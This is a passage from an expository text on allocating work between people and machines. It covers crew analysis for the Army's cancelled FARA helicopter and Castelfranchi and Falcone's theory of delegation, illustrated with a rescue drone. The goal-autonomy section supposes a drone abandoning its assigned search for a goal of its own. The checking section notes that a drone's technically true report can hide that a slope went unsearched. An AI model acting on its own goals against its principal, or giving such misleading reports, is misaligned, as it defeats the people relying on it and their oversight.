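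In further sessions with one experienced pilot, the team built an *abstraction hierarchy*. This is a diagram that describes a system at several levels, from its purpose at the top to its equipment at the bottom. For a scouting mission, a simplified version might run as follows:

1. *Purpose:* tell the commander where the enemy's air defences are.
2. *Priorities:* get reliable information without exposing the aircraft.
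3. *Functions:* find radars, avoid detection, report what matters.
4. *Processes:* pick up radio signals, fly behind hills, send data.
5. *Equipment:* the drones, the helicopter, the radios.

Each entry in the hierarchy is a means of achieving the entries above it and a reason for the entries below it. For example, the crew flies behind hills to avoid detection, and avoids detection to keep from exposing the aircraft. The hierarchy is useful for a machine that does not exist yet because the upper levels change slowly. Even if engineers replace every radio and drone, a person or machine will still have to find the radars and decide what is worth reporting.

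An abstraction hierarchy leaves out who does what. The omission is deliberate, because a designer who starts with "the copilot's tasks" has already decided part of the allocation.

### Exploring alternative distributions of work

The next step is to find out when each function has to happen. A *contextual activity template* is a grid with the functions down the side and the situations across the top, such as the flight out, the search, the attack and the return. The analyst marks the situations in which each function usually happens and those in which it could happen but usually doesn't.

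Each column shows which functions need the crew's attention at the same time. During the search, a crew may have to fly low, direct the drones and report to other forces all at once. The rows show which work could move to a quieter time. A crew could, for example, plan the drones' routes during the flight out and only adjust them during the search.

The designer can then assign the functions in several ways. For the search, a simplified set of options might be:

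| Function during the search | Two pilots | One pilot | No pilot on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying low and clear of obstacles | First pilot | Software, with the pilot ready to take over | Software |
| Directing the drones | Second pilot | Pilot | Remote operator |
| Deciding what to report | Second pilot, consulting the first | Pilot | Remote operator |

With one pilot, the designer could also let the pilot fly and have software direct the drones, which would keep the pilot's flying skills in use but give the software more of the scouting. Engineers at Bell, which is building another of the Army's new aircraft, were developing something in between. *Autonomy Demos and the Evolution of Optimally Crewed Vehicles* (Christensen, Lusardi and Govers, 2024) describes a "digital co-pilot" that helps when the crew calls on it and can also give warnings or move the controls itself when safety requires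 it. Such a system would need its own column because its share of the flying changes from minute to minute.

Sushereba and colleagues produced sample crews for FARA's attack mission in this way to give Army officials and pilots something to react to. People find it easier to criticise a specific proposal than to describe the ideal crew for an aircraft they have never seen.

### Examining interdependencies

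In the one-pilot column, the pilot directs the drones while software flies the helicopter, and the two jobs depend on each other. If a drone finds a radar behind the next hill, the software has to change course, so it needs the drone's report. If the software turns sharply to avoid a power line, the helicopter may lose its radio link with a drone, so the pilot needs to know a turn is coming. The designer records each of these needs in an interdependence analysis table, as in coactive design.

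Roth and colleagues ask designers to do this for off-nominal conditions as well as routine ones, and the answers can differ. Suppose dust blinds the sensors the software uses to fly. With two pilots, the first pilot is already looking outside and can take the controls. The single pilot has been studying the drones' pictures and, with the helicopter close to the ground, must find out where it is, what it is doing and what has failed. With no pilot on board, the remote operator has only the pictures the aircraft can send, and an enemy may be jamming the link.

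The crews that look similar in routine flight therefore differ when something fails. Much of the second pilot's value comes from being available at those times. A designer who examined only routine missions would miss that value and might see the second pilot as an expensive way to direct a few drones.

*Assessing the Number of Crew for Mars Against Trade Space Parameters* (Dempsey, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the size of this effect. It modelled astronauts in orbit around Mars who support two others walking on the surface. Flight controllers on Earth do this job for spacewalks from the International Space Station, but the radio delay would rule that out at Mars. The researchers gave one astronaut the duties of three flight controllers. In a simulated spacewalk without complications, that astronaut was overloaded about 11% of the time. Adding one complex failure raised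 this to 24%. The model was based on a real station spacewalk that had gone rather smoothly, so even the 11% may be an underestimate.

### Modelling workload with IMPRINT

Those figures came from the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, or IMPRINT, a program that the Army Research Laboratory developed in the 1990s. The helicopter team used it too. An analyst builds a model in roughly these steps:

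1. Break the mission into tasks, and specify how long each takes, what triggers it and who does it.
2. Rate how heavily each task draws on vision, hearing, thought and physical movement.
3. Run the mission in simulation, letting tasks overlap as they would in flight.
4. Add up the demands on each person at every moment, and record when the total passes a limit that stands for overload.
5. Give some tasks to another person or to software, run the mission again and compare.

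*Using Modeling to Predict the Effects of Automation* (Abreu, Girton and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example for the Future Vertical Lift programme. Abreu, Girton and their colleagues, Army officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, modelled part of a medical evacuation flight in a Black Hawk, from just after take-off until just before the hover. Six pilots talked them through the tasks and rated the workload. The officers then automated six communication tasks: listening to the radio (once for the pilot and once for the copilot), entering a channel, selecting a channel, adjusting the volume and sending a digital message. The crew still handled conversation inside the aircraft, and the copilot could still transmit freely and take notes.

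With all six tasks automated, predicted overload fell by 55.9% for the pilot, 14.4% for the copilot and 28% for the two together. If the last figure pools the other two, the copilot must have had about two-thirds of the overload before automation, so the automation gave more relief to the person who needed it less. A designer could return to the second activity and try moving some of the copilot's remaining work to the pilot, who now has time for it.

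Abreu and colleagues report that the difference between the models is statistically significant. Because the test compares simulated flights, it shows only that the change was larger than the simulation's random variation, not that real pilots would feel the same relief. Whether they would depends on the ratings from six people and on whether the analyst has included all the work that automation creates. Software that monitors the radio will sometimes miss a call or pass on the wrong one, and a pilot who suspects this may keep listening. The officers acknowledged that IMPRINT could not show how much pilots would trust the automation or how tired they would be. They wanted to repeat the work with more pilots and then test it in a flight simulator.

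Other designers have used the tool on its own or with one other method. Lampazzi and Pankok (2022), in *Task Analysis and Predictive Workload Modeling for Autonomous Aircraft*, combined it with step-by-step walk-throughs to divide tasks between a pilot and an autonomous flight control system. Drake and colleagues combined a simulation with the interdependence analysis from coactive design in work for the Marine Corps on a mission with a piloted aircraft, a drone and a ground station.

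### Exploring the trade-space

By this stage the designer has several candidate crews, a list of what each would need and some workload estimates. This information doesn't settle which crew to choose, because their advantages and drawbacks can't be measured in a common unit. A second pilot gives the team spare capacity but adds weight and puts another life at risk. An empty cockpit puts nobody in danger, but the mission may depend on a radio link.

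Sushereba and colleagues planned a workshop of several days to address this. Army officials and experienced operators would do exercises that immersed them in the future setting, then assess each crew option against a common set of factors, which the team called a trade-space framework. The workshop was meant to produce recommendations on crewing, with the risks of each option and the technology it would need. Because the programme is still deciding what to build, a crew recommendation is more useful if it specifies that technology. For example, a recommendation that one pilot is enough if the software can fly low through dust without help would give engineers a requirement and identify an assumption the Army would be relying on.

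A workshop like this can reveal disagreements that a calculation would hide. If one officer gives most weight to protecting the crew and another to finding the enemy, they may prefer different crews while agreeing on every fact. But the result depends partly on who attends and how confident the most senior person sounds. The method also can't ensure that the experts are right about an aircraft none of them has flown.

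Mitre, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, separately studied the no-pilot option for the Army. Its researchers used development documents, academic papers and interviews with air cavalry soldiers. C4ISRNET reported that they estimated a fully autonomous system would be inadequate at more than three-quarters of the tasks they studied by 2030. They found at least 10 high-risk and 18 medium-risk obstacles, including software's weakness at perceiving a scene, making decisions and working out what others intend.

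The forecast dates from early 2023, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so the share may well be too high now. The question was also narrow. John Wurts, an engineer at Mitre, described asking the no-pilot aircraft to do the same tasks as a crew. That is a sensible test of whether software can replace a crew in this helicopter, but it can't rule out a different arrangement of people and machines that gets the same information by other means, such as many cheap drones that each look at a small area.

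### From four activities to six

The group published versions of its method with different numbers of steps. Ernst, Militello and colleagues (2019) described five activities in a helicopter engineering conference paper, *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift*. In a later *Journal of Aircraft* paper, Ernst, Militello and Roth described six activities under the name *Integrated Cognitive Analysis* and applied them to FARA's attack mission.

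| Matter | Four activities (review) | Five activities (conference paper) | Six activities (Integrated Cognitive Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future setting | No separate activity | No separate activity | Represent the envisioned world |
| The demands of the work | Analyse demands and requirements | Analyse demands and requirements | Identify cognitive requirements; identify the demands of the envisioned world |
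| Candidate teams | Explore alternative distributions | Identify and evaluate alternatives | No separate activity: design concepts come out of the earlier work |
| Interdependencies | Examine them | Analyse them | Explore them |
| Simulation | No separate activity | Evaluate options with models | Model and simulate |
| Trade-space | Explore it, as the last activity | Analyse it, as the first activity | Analyse it, as the last activity |

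Two of the changes look like responses to the helicopter project. Describing the future setting became a separate activity, which is necessary when the aircraft and its missions are both still uncertain. Modelling also became a separate activity, so a designer who follows the six steps can't rely on discussion alone.

The first three activities, which Ernst and colleagues call foundational, produce design concepts, and the last three, which they call evaluative, refine them. But generating alternatives is no longer a separate activity. A hurried team could complete all six activities with one favoured crew, refining it carefully without ever comparing it with a serious alternative. The four-activity version makes that harder, because the designer has to produce several crews before examining any of them.

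Every version of the approach is meant to correct the same faults in older methods. According to Ernst and colleagues, those methods led to systems that used the machine's strengths but neglected the person's, broke down in off-nominal events, and took more work to manage than expected.

### The work of managing automation

In 2020 the Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory paid several of the same researchers to study whether crews of the new aircraft would be overloaded. *Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study* (Ernst, Militello and colleagues, 2020) covers FARA and a larger troop-carrying aircraft, the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft.

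Roth and colleagues began with the point that automating a task relieves a person of that task but adds the work of managing the automation. People often overlook this added work and assume that the person's workload falls by the full amount of work in the task. The pilot has to keep track of what the automation is doing, check which mode it is in and whether it is working properly, and anticipate what it will do next. If the original task took an amount of effort *T* and managing the automation takes *M*, the pilot's workload falls by *T* − *M*. When *M* is larger than *T*, the automation has made the pilot busier.

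Automation may also raise the pilot's peak workload even if it lowers the average. While the automation works, the pilot's effort on the task is *M*. When it fails, the pilot has to do the task by hand, which takes *T*, and find out what went wrong, which takes some further effort *D*. This is Bainbridge's argument expressed as a workload model. A modeller can account for it by including *M* and *D* in the simulation as tasks, instead of just deleting *T*.

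Pilots tend to be optimistic about automation. In *What Tasks to Automate*, Carter, Griffith and colleagues (2021) asked Army helicopter pilots to rate the workload of a simple evacuation flight and a difficult one. The median score was about 9 for the simple flight and 76 for the difficult one. In follow-up interviews, all the pilots expected automation to reduce their workload in complex situations, though they differed on how much. They were predicting the effect of equipment they had not used, and may have overlooked the work of monitoring it. They could still be right, since managing the automation may take less work than it replaces.

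Carter and colleagues also found that no single factor dominated. The most influential factor in the difficult flight was the pilot's own experience, which cannot be automated. They concluded that automating one thing would not reduce workload by much, and that pilots would need help in many areas. Each area would bring its own *M*, and the pilot would have to handle the total. Several aids that are each worth having might together give one person too many things to watch.

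Ernst and colleagues identified seven features of the new aircraft that would probably affect workload:

- working with drones launched from the aircraft
- more agile flight, including in poor visibility
- sending and receiving more data
- combining information from many sensors
- surviving more complex threats
- a faster pace of operations
- managing several levels of supervised autonomy

The last of these is hidden work by definition, and so is much of the first. They still concluded that the Army was "on track" to deliver aircraft that would avoid overload severe enough to compromise a mission.

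The two findings are compatible, because a team that knows about the hidden work can design for it. Decades of accidents and experiments support the claim that automation creates new work, but the reassuring forecast depends on changes in tactics and on the expected results of research that the Army was still doing or had only planned. The forecast was also conditional on the Army fully funding the research, testing an integrated cockpit often in simulators and in flight, stating what people would do with each new technology, providing reliable automation and training the crews.

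The researchers also had a stake in the answer because the Army funded both this study and their earlier work on crewing. Such funding is normal in military research, and according to the report's disclaimer, the opinions are the researchers' own. But their list of risks deserves more weight than their verdict, because having a sponsor made the risks no easier to report.

### The aircraft that never flew a mission

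The Army cancelled FARA in 2024. A later photo caption on the C4ISRNET article notes that mostly unmanned systems will replace it.

The Army never put the helicopter into service, so nobody could compare the predicted workload with a working crew's. No one knows whether one pilot could have flown the attack mission, whether the interdependence analysis found the failures that mattered, or whether pilots would have used the new equipment or left it behind like the infrared sensor.

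But the cancellation is not evidence against the method, because an Army can drop an aircraft over its price, a change in strategy or the arrival of cheap drones, however well someone has planned its cockpit. The replacement does show how much depends on which options designers include in the trade-space. A study of the helicopter's crew could compare two pilots, one pilot and no pilot, but it had no reason to include the option the Army eventually chose, which was to do much of the scouting without that helicopter.

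Some of the predictions may still be tested. The 2020 workload study also covered the Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army was still acquiring in 2025, according to SLDinfo's *The Paradigm Shift in Maritime Operations*. Researchers could measure its crews' workload in simulators and in flight, and check whether the hidden work appears where the study predicted. The attack-mission analysis would be harder to apply, because this aircraft is a troop carrier.

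NASA has also taken up the idea of a trade-space for crews. Dempsey and colleagues cite the helicopter team's crewing report to the Army among the sources for their Mars method. They list the tasks, choose routine and off-nominal situations to model, and compare crews of different sizes. NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) reports that one of the models predicted a Mars-bound ship would need more than six astronauts to complete as many hours of work as four do on the space station. The researchers recommended only the method of analysis, not a crew size. NASA's interest suggests that engineers elsewhere find the approach usable, but it isn't evidence that the predictions are accurate, since no crew has yet flown to Mars.

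### Cost, judgement and missing comparisons

A full analysis takes interviews, diagrams, simulation models and several days of senior officers' time, and by 2022 the group had worked on the Army's new aircraft for four years. Sushereba and colleagues do not calculate whether the benefits justify this effort, but they argue that specialists, who usually evaluate a technology after it exists, would do more good by helping to generate the requirements early. The infrared sensor supports this, because a few conversations with pilots about where it would go might have prevented a costly installation. It also suggests that a less extensive analysis would have been enough in that case.

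The approach uses expert judgement at every stage. Pilots describe the work, rate the workload and assess the candidate crews, and analysts decide which of their remarks to include in the models. If the same people supply the ratings and later find the model's output convincing, their agreement proves little. The team drew on several kinds of people, and Sushereba and colleagues argue that operators, researchers and planners each have a valuable but incomplete view. Combining these views protects against one person's blind spot, but not against a belief that everyone shares, such as the overconfidence about new technology that Woods and Dekker warned of.

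In a later report for the Army, *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) recommended testing new cockpit technologies in realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones. They wanted evaluators to combine several measures, such as the mission's outcome, how the pilots reached it, the pilots' own assessments and physiological signs of effort. They worked through two hypothetical examples, a landing aid and an aid for commanding drones. They also advised the Army to keep validating the measures and to develop ways of testing several technologies in one cockpit, where one aid may contradict another.

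Such tests would show whether an aid helps pilots, but it would take a different experiment to show whether the four activities lead to better designs than a single method. Two groups of designers could receive the same brief, with one using the full approach and the other using only a workload model or a capability list. Pilots could then fly both designs in a simulator without knowing which group produced which. A cheaper alternative would be to give analysts the plans of an older system whose problems are on record but unknown to them. For example, they could receive the drawings for the infrared sensor, the accident rules and the certification limits. The experiment would test whether analysts using the full approach predict that pilots would leave the sensor behind, and whether analysts using only one method miss it.

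## Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of delegation

The Army's analysts divided a crew's work years before anyone could have flown the helicopter. Pilots make smaller decisions more often, during flight. For example, a pilot cleared to descend to 11,000 feet can let the autopilot level the aircraft or do it by hand. The designers allocated this task once, when they built an autopilot that could do it, but pilots decide on every flight whether to delegate it.

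Castelfranchi and Falcone, who worked at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, studied decisions like the pilot's. A designer allocates functions on behalf of the system's future users, usually before the work begins, and takes no part in the work. A *client* delegates part of its own plan to a *contractor*, often while carrying out the rest, and can change its mind halfway. The designer's allocation limits what a client can delegate successfully, but the client can still try to delegate more, as when a pilot relies on an autopilot for something its designers didn't build it to do.

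### Why they wanted a theory

In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) gave three reasons for developing such a theory. First, computer scientists often described a software agent as a program that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf, so they needed an account of what it means to be given a task by somebody. Second, Castelfranchi and Falcone thought that degrees of autonomy should be based on kinds of delegation. Third, any theory of cooperation has to connect one agent's reliance on another with the other's willingness to help.

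*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a 1999 symposium paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi, distinguishes two kinds of dependence in delegation. Under *weak dependence*, the client could do the job but would rather not. People tend to think of delegation this way, as a means of getting rid of chores. Under *strong dependence*, the client can't do the job because it lacks up-to-date local knowledge, expertise, speed of reaction, or a physical skill that requires constant feedback on the spot. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected software agents to be most useful under strong dependence.

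Suppose a walker is missing in a mountain valley, and a rescue coordinator at the road has a search drone. She could steer it along the road herself, so delegating that flight only saves her effort. But she can't steer it through a gully behind a ridge, where the wind shifts every few seconds and the pictures reach her late. Whatever flies the drone there has to make decisions without her, so some autonomy is unavoidable.

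She can't hand over everything either, because she knows where the other search teams are and what the walker's family told the police, and the drone doesn't. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that people need autonomous machines and the machines need human supervision, because goals, knowledge and competence are spread between the two.

Like Fitts's list, this argument starts from what each side can do. But the coordinator has difficulty mostly because of where she is, not because of any general human weakness. Even an excellent pilot at the road would have the same trouble with the gully, whereas a better radio link would reduce it. So the argument depends less than Fitts's list does on how good machines are in a given decade.

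### Tasks, delegation and adoption

In the informal definition, agent A needs or likes an action of agent B and includes it in A's plan. A delegates a *task*, written τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action produces. For the coordinator, α might be flying over the north slope with a heat-sensing camera, and g might be that she has usable pictures of the whole slope before dark.

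The two parts belong together because a client who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and a client who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that would bring it about, even without knowing which one. The distinction still matters because the action can be carried out without producing the result. For example, the drone may complete its route in fog and return with pictures that show nothing.

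Two operators express the two sides of the relation:

- *Delegates(A B τ)* means that A delegates the task τ to B.
- *Adopts(B A τ)* means that B adopts the task τ for A.

B *adopts* A's goal when B has the goal because A has it, and only for as long as A does. If the missing walker phones from a hotel, the coordinator no longer wants the pictures. A drone that had adopted her goal would stop searching when it learned this, whereas a drone that simply had the goal of photographing the slope would carry on. Adoption can also occur when A has a need but no plan. For example, the owner of a private drone might hear of the missing walker and start searching before the coordinator has planned anything.

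Falcone and Castelfranchi define both relations by what the agents believe, want and intend. Delegation may therefore involve no visible exchange between client and contractor, and may exist only in the mind of one of them.

### Weak delegation

Suppose the coordinator has no drone. The forest service is flying one over the valley to look for fires, and it posts the thermal images and the planned route on a public map. The drone is due over the north slope at about four o'clock. Without telling anyone at the forest service, the coordinator sends all her volunteers to the south slope and waits for the images.

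This is *weak delegation*, in which the client exploits something that the contractor is going to do anyway. Falcone and Castelfranchi give these conditions for it:

- (a) Achieving the task is a goal of the client. The coordinator wants pictures of the north slope.
- (b) The client believes that some other agent has the power to achieve it. She believes that the forest service's drone has the camera, the battery and the range.
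- (c) The client believes that this agent will achieve it in time. She has seen the route and expects the pictures before dark. If the contractor is an agent with a mind, the client must also believe that it intends to achieve the task in time.
- (d) The client prefers to achieve the task through this agent.
- (e) The client has the goal that the task should come about through this agent.
- (f) The client has the goal of not achieving the task itself, for as long as (e) holds.

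"Prefers" in (d) means that the client believes it depends on the contractor, either for the task itself or for some larger goal that the task serves. The coordinator could send volunteers up the north slope, but then she would have nobody for the south slope, so she depends on the drone for the larger goal of searching the whole valley before dark.

The first four conditions make up the *potential for relying on* the contractor, which Falcone and Castelfranchi identify with the client's trust. The last two make up the *decision to rely on* the contractor. The coordinator might satisfy (a) to (d) and still send two volunteers up the north slope to be safe. She would then consider the drone reliable but not rely on it. Under condition (f), she refrains from acting herself because she relies on the drone. If the forest service posts a notice that the drone has returned to base, she gives up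 (e) and no longer has that reason to keep people off the slope.

A client can meet the definition even if all of the client's beliefs are false. The coordinator still satisfies every condition even if the drone's camera failed an hour ago. Because the definition includes unwise reliance, it is useful for describing accidents, in which people have often relied on something that was never going to happen.

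The conditions don't require the contractor to know about the client or to have a mind, so a client can weakly delegate to a thermostat. Many people would hesitate to call this delegation, and Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the client as exploiting the contractor. "Reliance" would be closer to ordinary English. Still, the wide definition shows how much a request adds, because the coordinator has very little protection without one. If the forest service calls its drone back at half past three, nobody there has any reason to warn her. In the terms of coactive design, she can observe and predict the drone but can't direct it, and its operators can't observe her.

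Condition (f) also excludes some good practice. A coordinator who wants two independent searches of the same slope might photograph it herself while the drone does too. Under this definition she would not be delegating to the drone, even though she would be using its help. The interdependence tables of Johnson and colleagues can represent such overlapping help.

### Mild and strict delegation

If the fire-watching drone isn't due to pass over the north slope, the coordinator can have a volunteer light a flare there, because she knows that the drone's software steers it towards any strong source of heat. The drone changes course and photographs the area, again without a request or an agreement. This is *mild delegation*, in which the client deliberately induces the behaviour that it wants to exploit, but the contractor still doesn't know that anyone is relying on it. A talk on the logic of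 the subject, *Delegation and mental states*, lists mild delegation between the weak and the strict forms of the 1998 theory.

*Strict delegation* rests on an explicit agreement. The contractor knows that the client is relying on it and accepts the task, often after some negotiation. Now suppose the coordinator has her own drone, with software that can accept or refuse a request. Before she asks, she must want the pictures, believe that the drone has the power to get them, and prefer to get them through the drone. The drone must also believe that it has that power.

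This list does not include her expectation that the drone will do the task. In the weak case, she had to predict the drone's behaviour before she could rely on it, but here the agreement gives her a reason to expect the pictures.

Once the two have agreed, a set of *mutual beliefs* holds between them. Each believes these things, each believes that the other believes them, and so on. Six of the ten are the conditions of weak delegation, which used to be private to the client and which both parties now recognise. The other four concern the contractor:

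- The drone believes that it has the power to achieve the task.
- The drone believes that achieving the task is a goal of the coordinator.
- The drone intends to achieve it.
- The drone has a *social commitment* to the coordinator to achieve it for her.

A commitment of this kind differs from an intention because it is owed to somebody. A volunteer who privately intends to climb the north slope can drop the idea without telling anyone, but if she has promised the coordinator to climb it, she should at least call the coordinator first. Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997) had already treated delegation and adoption as the basic ingredients of social commitment and contract. In strict delegation the two require each other, so Falcone and Castelfranchi treat them as one relation, which they call a contract.

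It is hard for a machine to meet this definition. A programmer can write software that stores information, goals and chosen plans, which researchers in this tradition call its beliefs, goals and intentions. It is much less clear what would count as a drone's social commitment. The software can record the tasks it has accepted and warn the coordinator if it can't complete them, which is most of what the coordinator needs in the field. But if the drone ignores the task and the walker dies, an inquiry will question the coordinator, the manufacturer and perhaps the programmers, rather than the drone. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, distinguishes his broad notion of delegation from delegation in institutions, which also transfers power and responsibility.

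Mutual belief is also difficult when the radio is poor. The drone sends its acceptance but can't tell whether the message arrived. The coordinator sends an acknowledgement but can't tell whether that arrived either. Computer scientists have proved that if any message might get lost, no number of messages can make both sides certain that they have agreed. Belief doesn't require certainty, so two parties who assume that messages normally arrive can still reach an agreement. That assumption is least safe when the drone is behind the ridge, where the coordinator most needs it to act without her.

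### Open and closed orders

A client can leave a contractor much or little to decide under the same agreement. In *closed delegation* the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute it. For example, the coordinator might order the drone to take off at three, fly twelve parallel lines over the north slope, 40 metres apart and 60 metres above the ground, take a picture every two seconds, and return.

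In *open delegation* she leaves part of the task unspecified. She can name an abstract action, such as searching the slope, or only a result, such as finding out before dark whether the walker is there. The drone then has to work out the route, height and speed. It might fly low through the trees and high over bare rock, and return to any place where the picture was unclear.

Most real orders are somewhere in between. *Delegation‐Based Collaboration* describes a system, partly tested in real flights, in which one person works with several drones in emergencies. A typical task specifies the area to scan and the speed, but not the path the drone flies within that area.

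Clients leave orders open partly from convenience or lack of skill, but Falcone and Castelfranchi put more weight on the client's ignorance of the world and of how it is changing. The coordinator can't specify a route around a fallen tree that she doesn't know about. They also argue that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, because the agent has to monitor and adjust its own movements as it acts. Even when told to fly the twelve parallel lines, the drone has to correct for each gust of wind.

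The client and the contractor can also disagree about how open an order is. Falcone and Castelfranchi define each kind of delegation twice, once by what the client believes it is delegating and once by what the contractor believes it is adopting. The coordinator may think "search the north slope" is precise because the slope on her map ends at the stream. If the slope continues on the far bank on the drone's map, the drone will assume the boundary is its to decide, and may use its battery on ground a team has already searched.

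In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) call trust the mental counterpart of delegation. They warn that a client with too much confidence may delegate too openly and oblige the contractor to make choices and plans that are beyond it. A client with too little confidence specifies too much, which wastes the contractor's competence and local information and gets in the way of a flexible solution. For example, if the coordinator insists on a height of 60 metres everywhere, the drone will pass over dense trees that it could have looked beneath.

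An order can also be open about whether to act. Compare three instructions about a first-aid kit that the drone carries:

1. Drop the kit at this spot.
2. If the walker is lying still, drop the kit.
3. If it is the case, drop the kit.

With the first instruction, the coordinator has made the decision. The second gives a condition, but the drone has to find out whether it holds, which may be complicated. A person lying still under a tree is hard to distinguish from a warm rock, and the drone may need to circle, descend and look again. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore count this instruction as partly open even though the condition is fully specified. The third doesn't state the condition, so the drone has to determine both what would justify dropping the kit and whether the situation qualifies. People often give each other such instructions ("call me if you need to") and rely on the other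 person to know roughly what they would have wanted.

Whenever a client leaves something open, it delegates a decision along with the action. The contractor must at least search for a plan and apply it, and sometimes choose between plans. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these *meta-actions*, and say that a contractor has *discretion* about a task when the client has delegated some decision about the task to it.

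The 1998 theory also covers whether the contractor may pass the task on to another agent (*subdelegation*). A drone running low on power could hand the upper half of the slope to a second drone. The coordinator might welcome this, but she may then be relying on a drone she didn't choose and doesn't know is flying.

### Checking and initiative

Somebody also has to check whether the search worked. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this "control", a confusing word for engineers, who use it for steering a machine. Checking means verifying that the action took place and that the other relevant results hold. It is an action like any other, so clients can do it themselves, delegate it or skip it. There are four basic options.

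| Who checks | What happens in the search | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor | The drone compares its pictures with the map and looks for gaps | An error in the drone's map affects the search and the check alike |
| A third party | A volunteer at the road goes through the pictures | The volunteer may not know what the coordinator needed |
| The client | The coordinator goes through the pictures herself | She has less time for the other teams |
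| Nobody | The coordinator marks the slope as searched when the drone lands | A missed gully remains marked as searched |

A report from the contractor may not be enough to check that the task was done. A drone searching a slope at level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale always reports that it has flown its route, but if fog hid the ground, the report is true even though the drone hasn't searched the slope.

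Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the choice among the four is often implicit, because it follows from the agents' roles or how they have worked together. The fourth option can then come about without anyone choosing it. Nobody checks the drone's pictures for gaps if the coordinator assumes that the drone does it and the drone's programmers assumed that a person would, even though both assumptions are reasonable. An explicit agreement on the search would not prevent this unless it also covered the check.

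*Initiative* concerns what prompts the contractor to act. A contractor can act *motu proprio*, of its own accord, by choosing the right moment for a task it already has. If the coordinator asks for pictures some time before dark, the drone might wait for the fog to lift or for its battery to charge. Its own state and surroundings trigger the action, and the coordinator may not know when it will begin. A contractor can also act without a request or go beyond one, as the drone would if it alerted the coordinator to an injured climber it had noticed.

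### How the contractor's autonomy grows

These distinctions let Falcone and Castelfranchi define autonomy through what the client has given up. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had already called autonomy a relational concept, much as the National Academies committee later treated it. The contractor is more autonomous of the client for a given task in three ways:

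- the more open the delegation is
- the more checking the client gives up or delegates to the contractor
- the more decisions the client delegates

Each follows because a client can limit a contractor either by fixing in advance what it does or by checking afterwards whether it did it. The coordinator's closed order fixes the route. If she replaces it with the open order, the drone can search in ways she would have ruled out. If she also stops looking at the pictures, she relies on the drone's own judgement of whether the search succeeded.

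The first and third ways overlap a good deal. An open order delegates decisions by definition, so a client can hardly increase openness without increasing discretion. The two are easier to separate if one measures how much of the task is unspecified and the other measures how much depends on the choice. Choosing a route may involve hundreds of small decisions for the drone, while "if it is the case, drop the kit" leaves the drone a single decision that could matter far more. Falcone and Castelfranchi don't offer a way to weigh one measure against the other.

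The list therefore can't be used to rank every pair of contractors by autonomy. Suppose one drone has a closed order and nobody checks its pictures, while another has an open order and the coordinator examines every picture as it arrives. The second drone has more freedom in its method but less freedom from supervision, so neither is more autonomous overall. A contractor is more autonomous than another if it has at least as much freedom in all three respects and more in at least one. Otherwise, somebody must specify which respect matters before the two can be compared. The airlines had the same difficulty with their single scale of automation levels.

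*The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) changes the list somewhat. It keeps openness and the degree and kind of checking, and adds the strength of the delegation (weak or strict) and whether the contractor may reopen the negotiation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call *meta-autonomy*. A drone with a closed order has little freedom in how it flies the route, but it might be free to reply that the route is unsafe and ask for another.

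What the contractor may decide also falls into kinds:

- *Executive autonomy* covers only the carrying out of a plan that the client has fully specified. The drone flies the twelve lines.
- *Planning autonomy* lets the contractor choose its own plan for a goal that the client has set. The drone works out how to search the slope.
- *Goal autonomy* lets the contractor have or find goals of its own. The drone might abandon the slope to map a rockfall because it ranks the map higher than the walker.

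The step from planning autonomy to goal autonomy is larger than the step before it. However freely the drone plans, its success still depends on whether the coordinator gets what she wanted. With goal autonomy, it may be trying to achieve something else. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, reserves full autonomy for agents with goals of their own. The 1999 definitions leave such goals out and assume a contractor that wants only to help. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a client can't use the three ways in which autonomy grows to judge how much freedom is safe to give a contractor whose goals may differ from the client's.

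Autonomy can also mean self-sufficiency, which is easy to confuse with these other meanings. A drone that depends on the coordinator's truck for power and on her computer for maps isn't self-sufficient, even if it plans every search itself. A drone with its own solar panels and maps may be able to fly only fixed routes. Designers who advertise greater autonomy may have improved either a system's self-sufficiency or its ability to plan for itself.

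### A plan that nobody knows in full

The coordinator's whole plan is to search the valley before dark. She gives the north slope to the drone, the south slope to her volunteers and the lake to a boat crew. This is *partial delegation*, since each contractor receives part of the plan and may have no information about the rest, as the drone has none about the boat.

Her orders are also open. She doesn't know which route the drone has chosen, how the volunteers have divided the slope, or where the boat crew will start. The contractors don't know about each other's parts either, so no one knows the whole plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a truly distributed plan, and add that at least one agent knows each part of it.

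Such a plan can be better than anything the coordinator could have written, because each part uses information that only the agent on the spot has, and agents can change their own part without going through her. If the volunteers find a bridge down, they can cross at the ford without asking anyone to redraw the search. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, say that a client must leave delegation incompletely specified to exploit this local knowledge and adaptation.

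The parts can also interfere with each other in ways that no participant can foresee. Suppose the coordinator calls in a rescue helicopter, which will cross the north slope at 100 metres, and the drone has decided to climb to 120 metres to look over a cliff. The coordinator doesn't know about the climb, and the drone has no information about the helicopter.

She can prevent a collision without knowing the drone's full route. She only needs to specify what the other parts of the plan depend on, in this case that the drone must stay below 60 metres, and can leave the other details of the search open. In *Delegation‐Based Collaboration*, the drones' tasks likewise have explicit times, areas, destinations and speeds, which the system uses to fit the tasks together.

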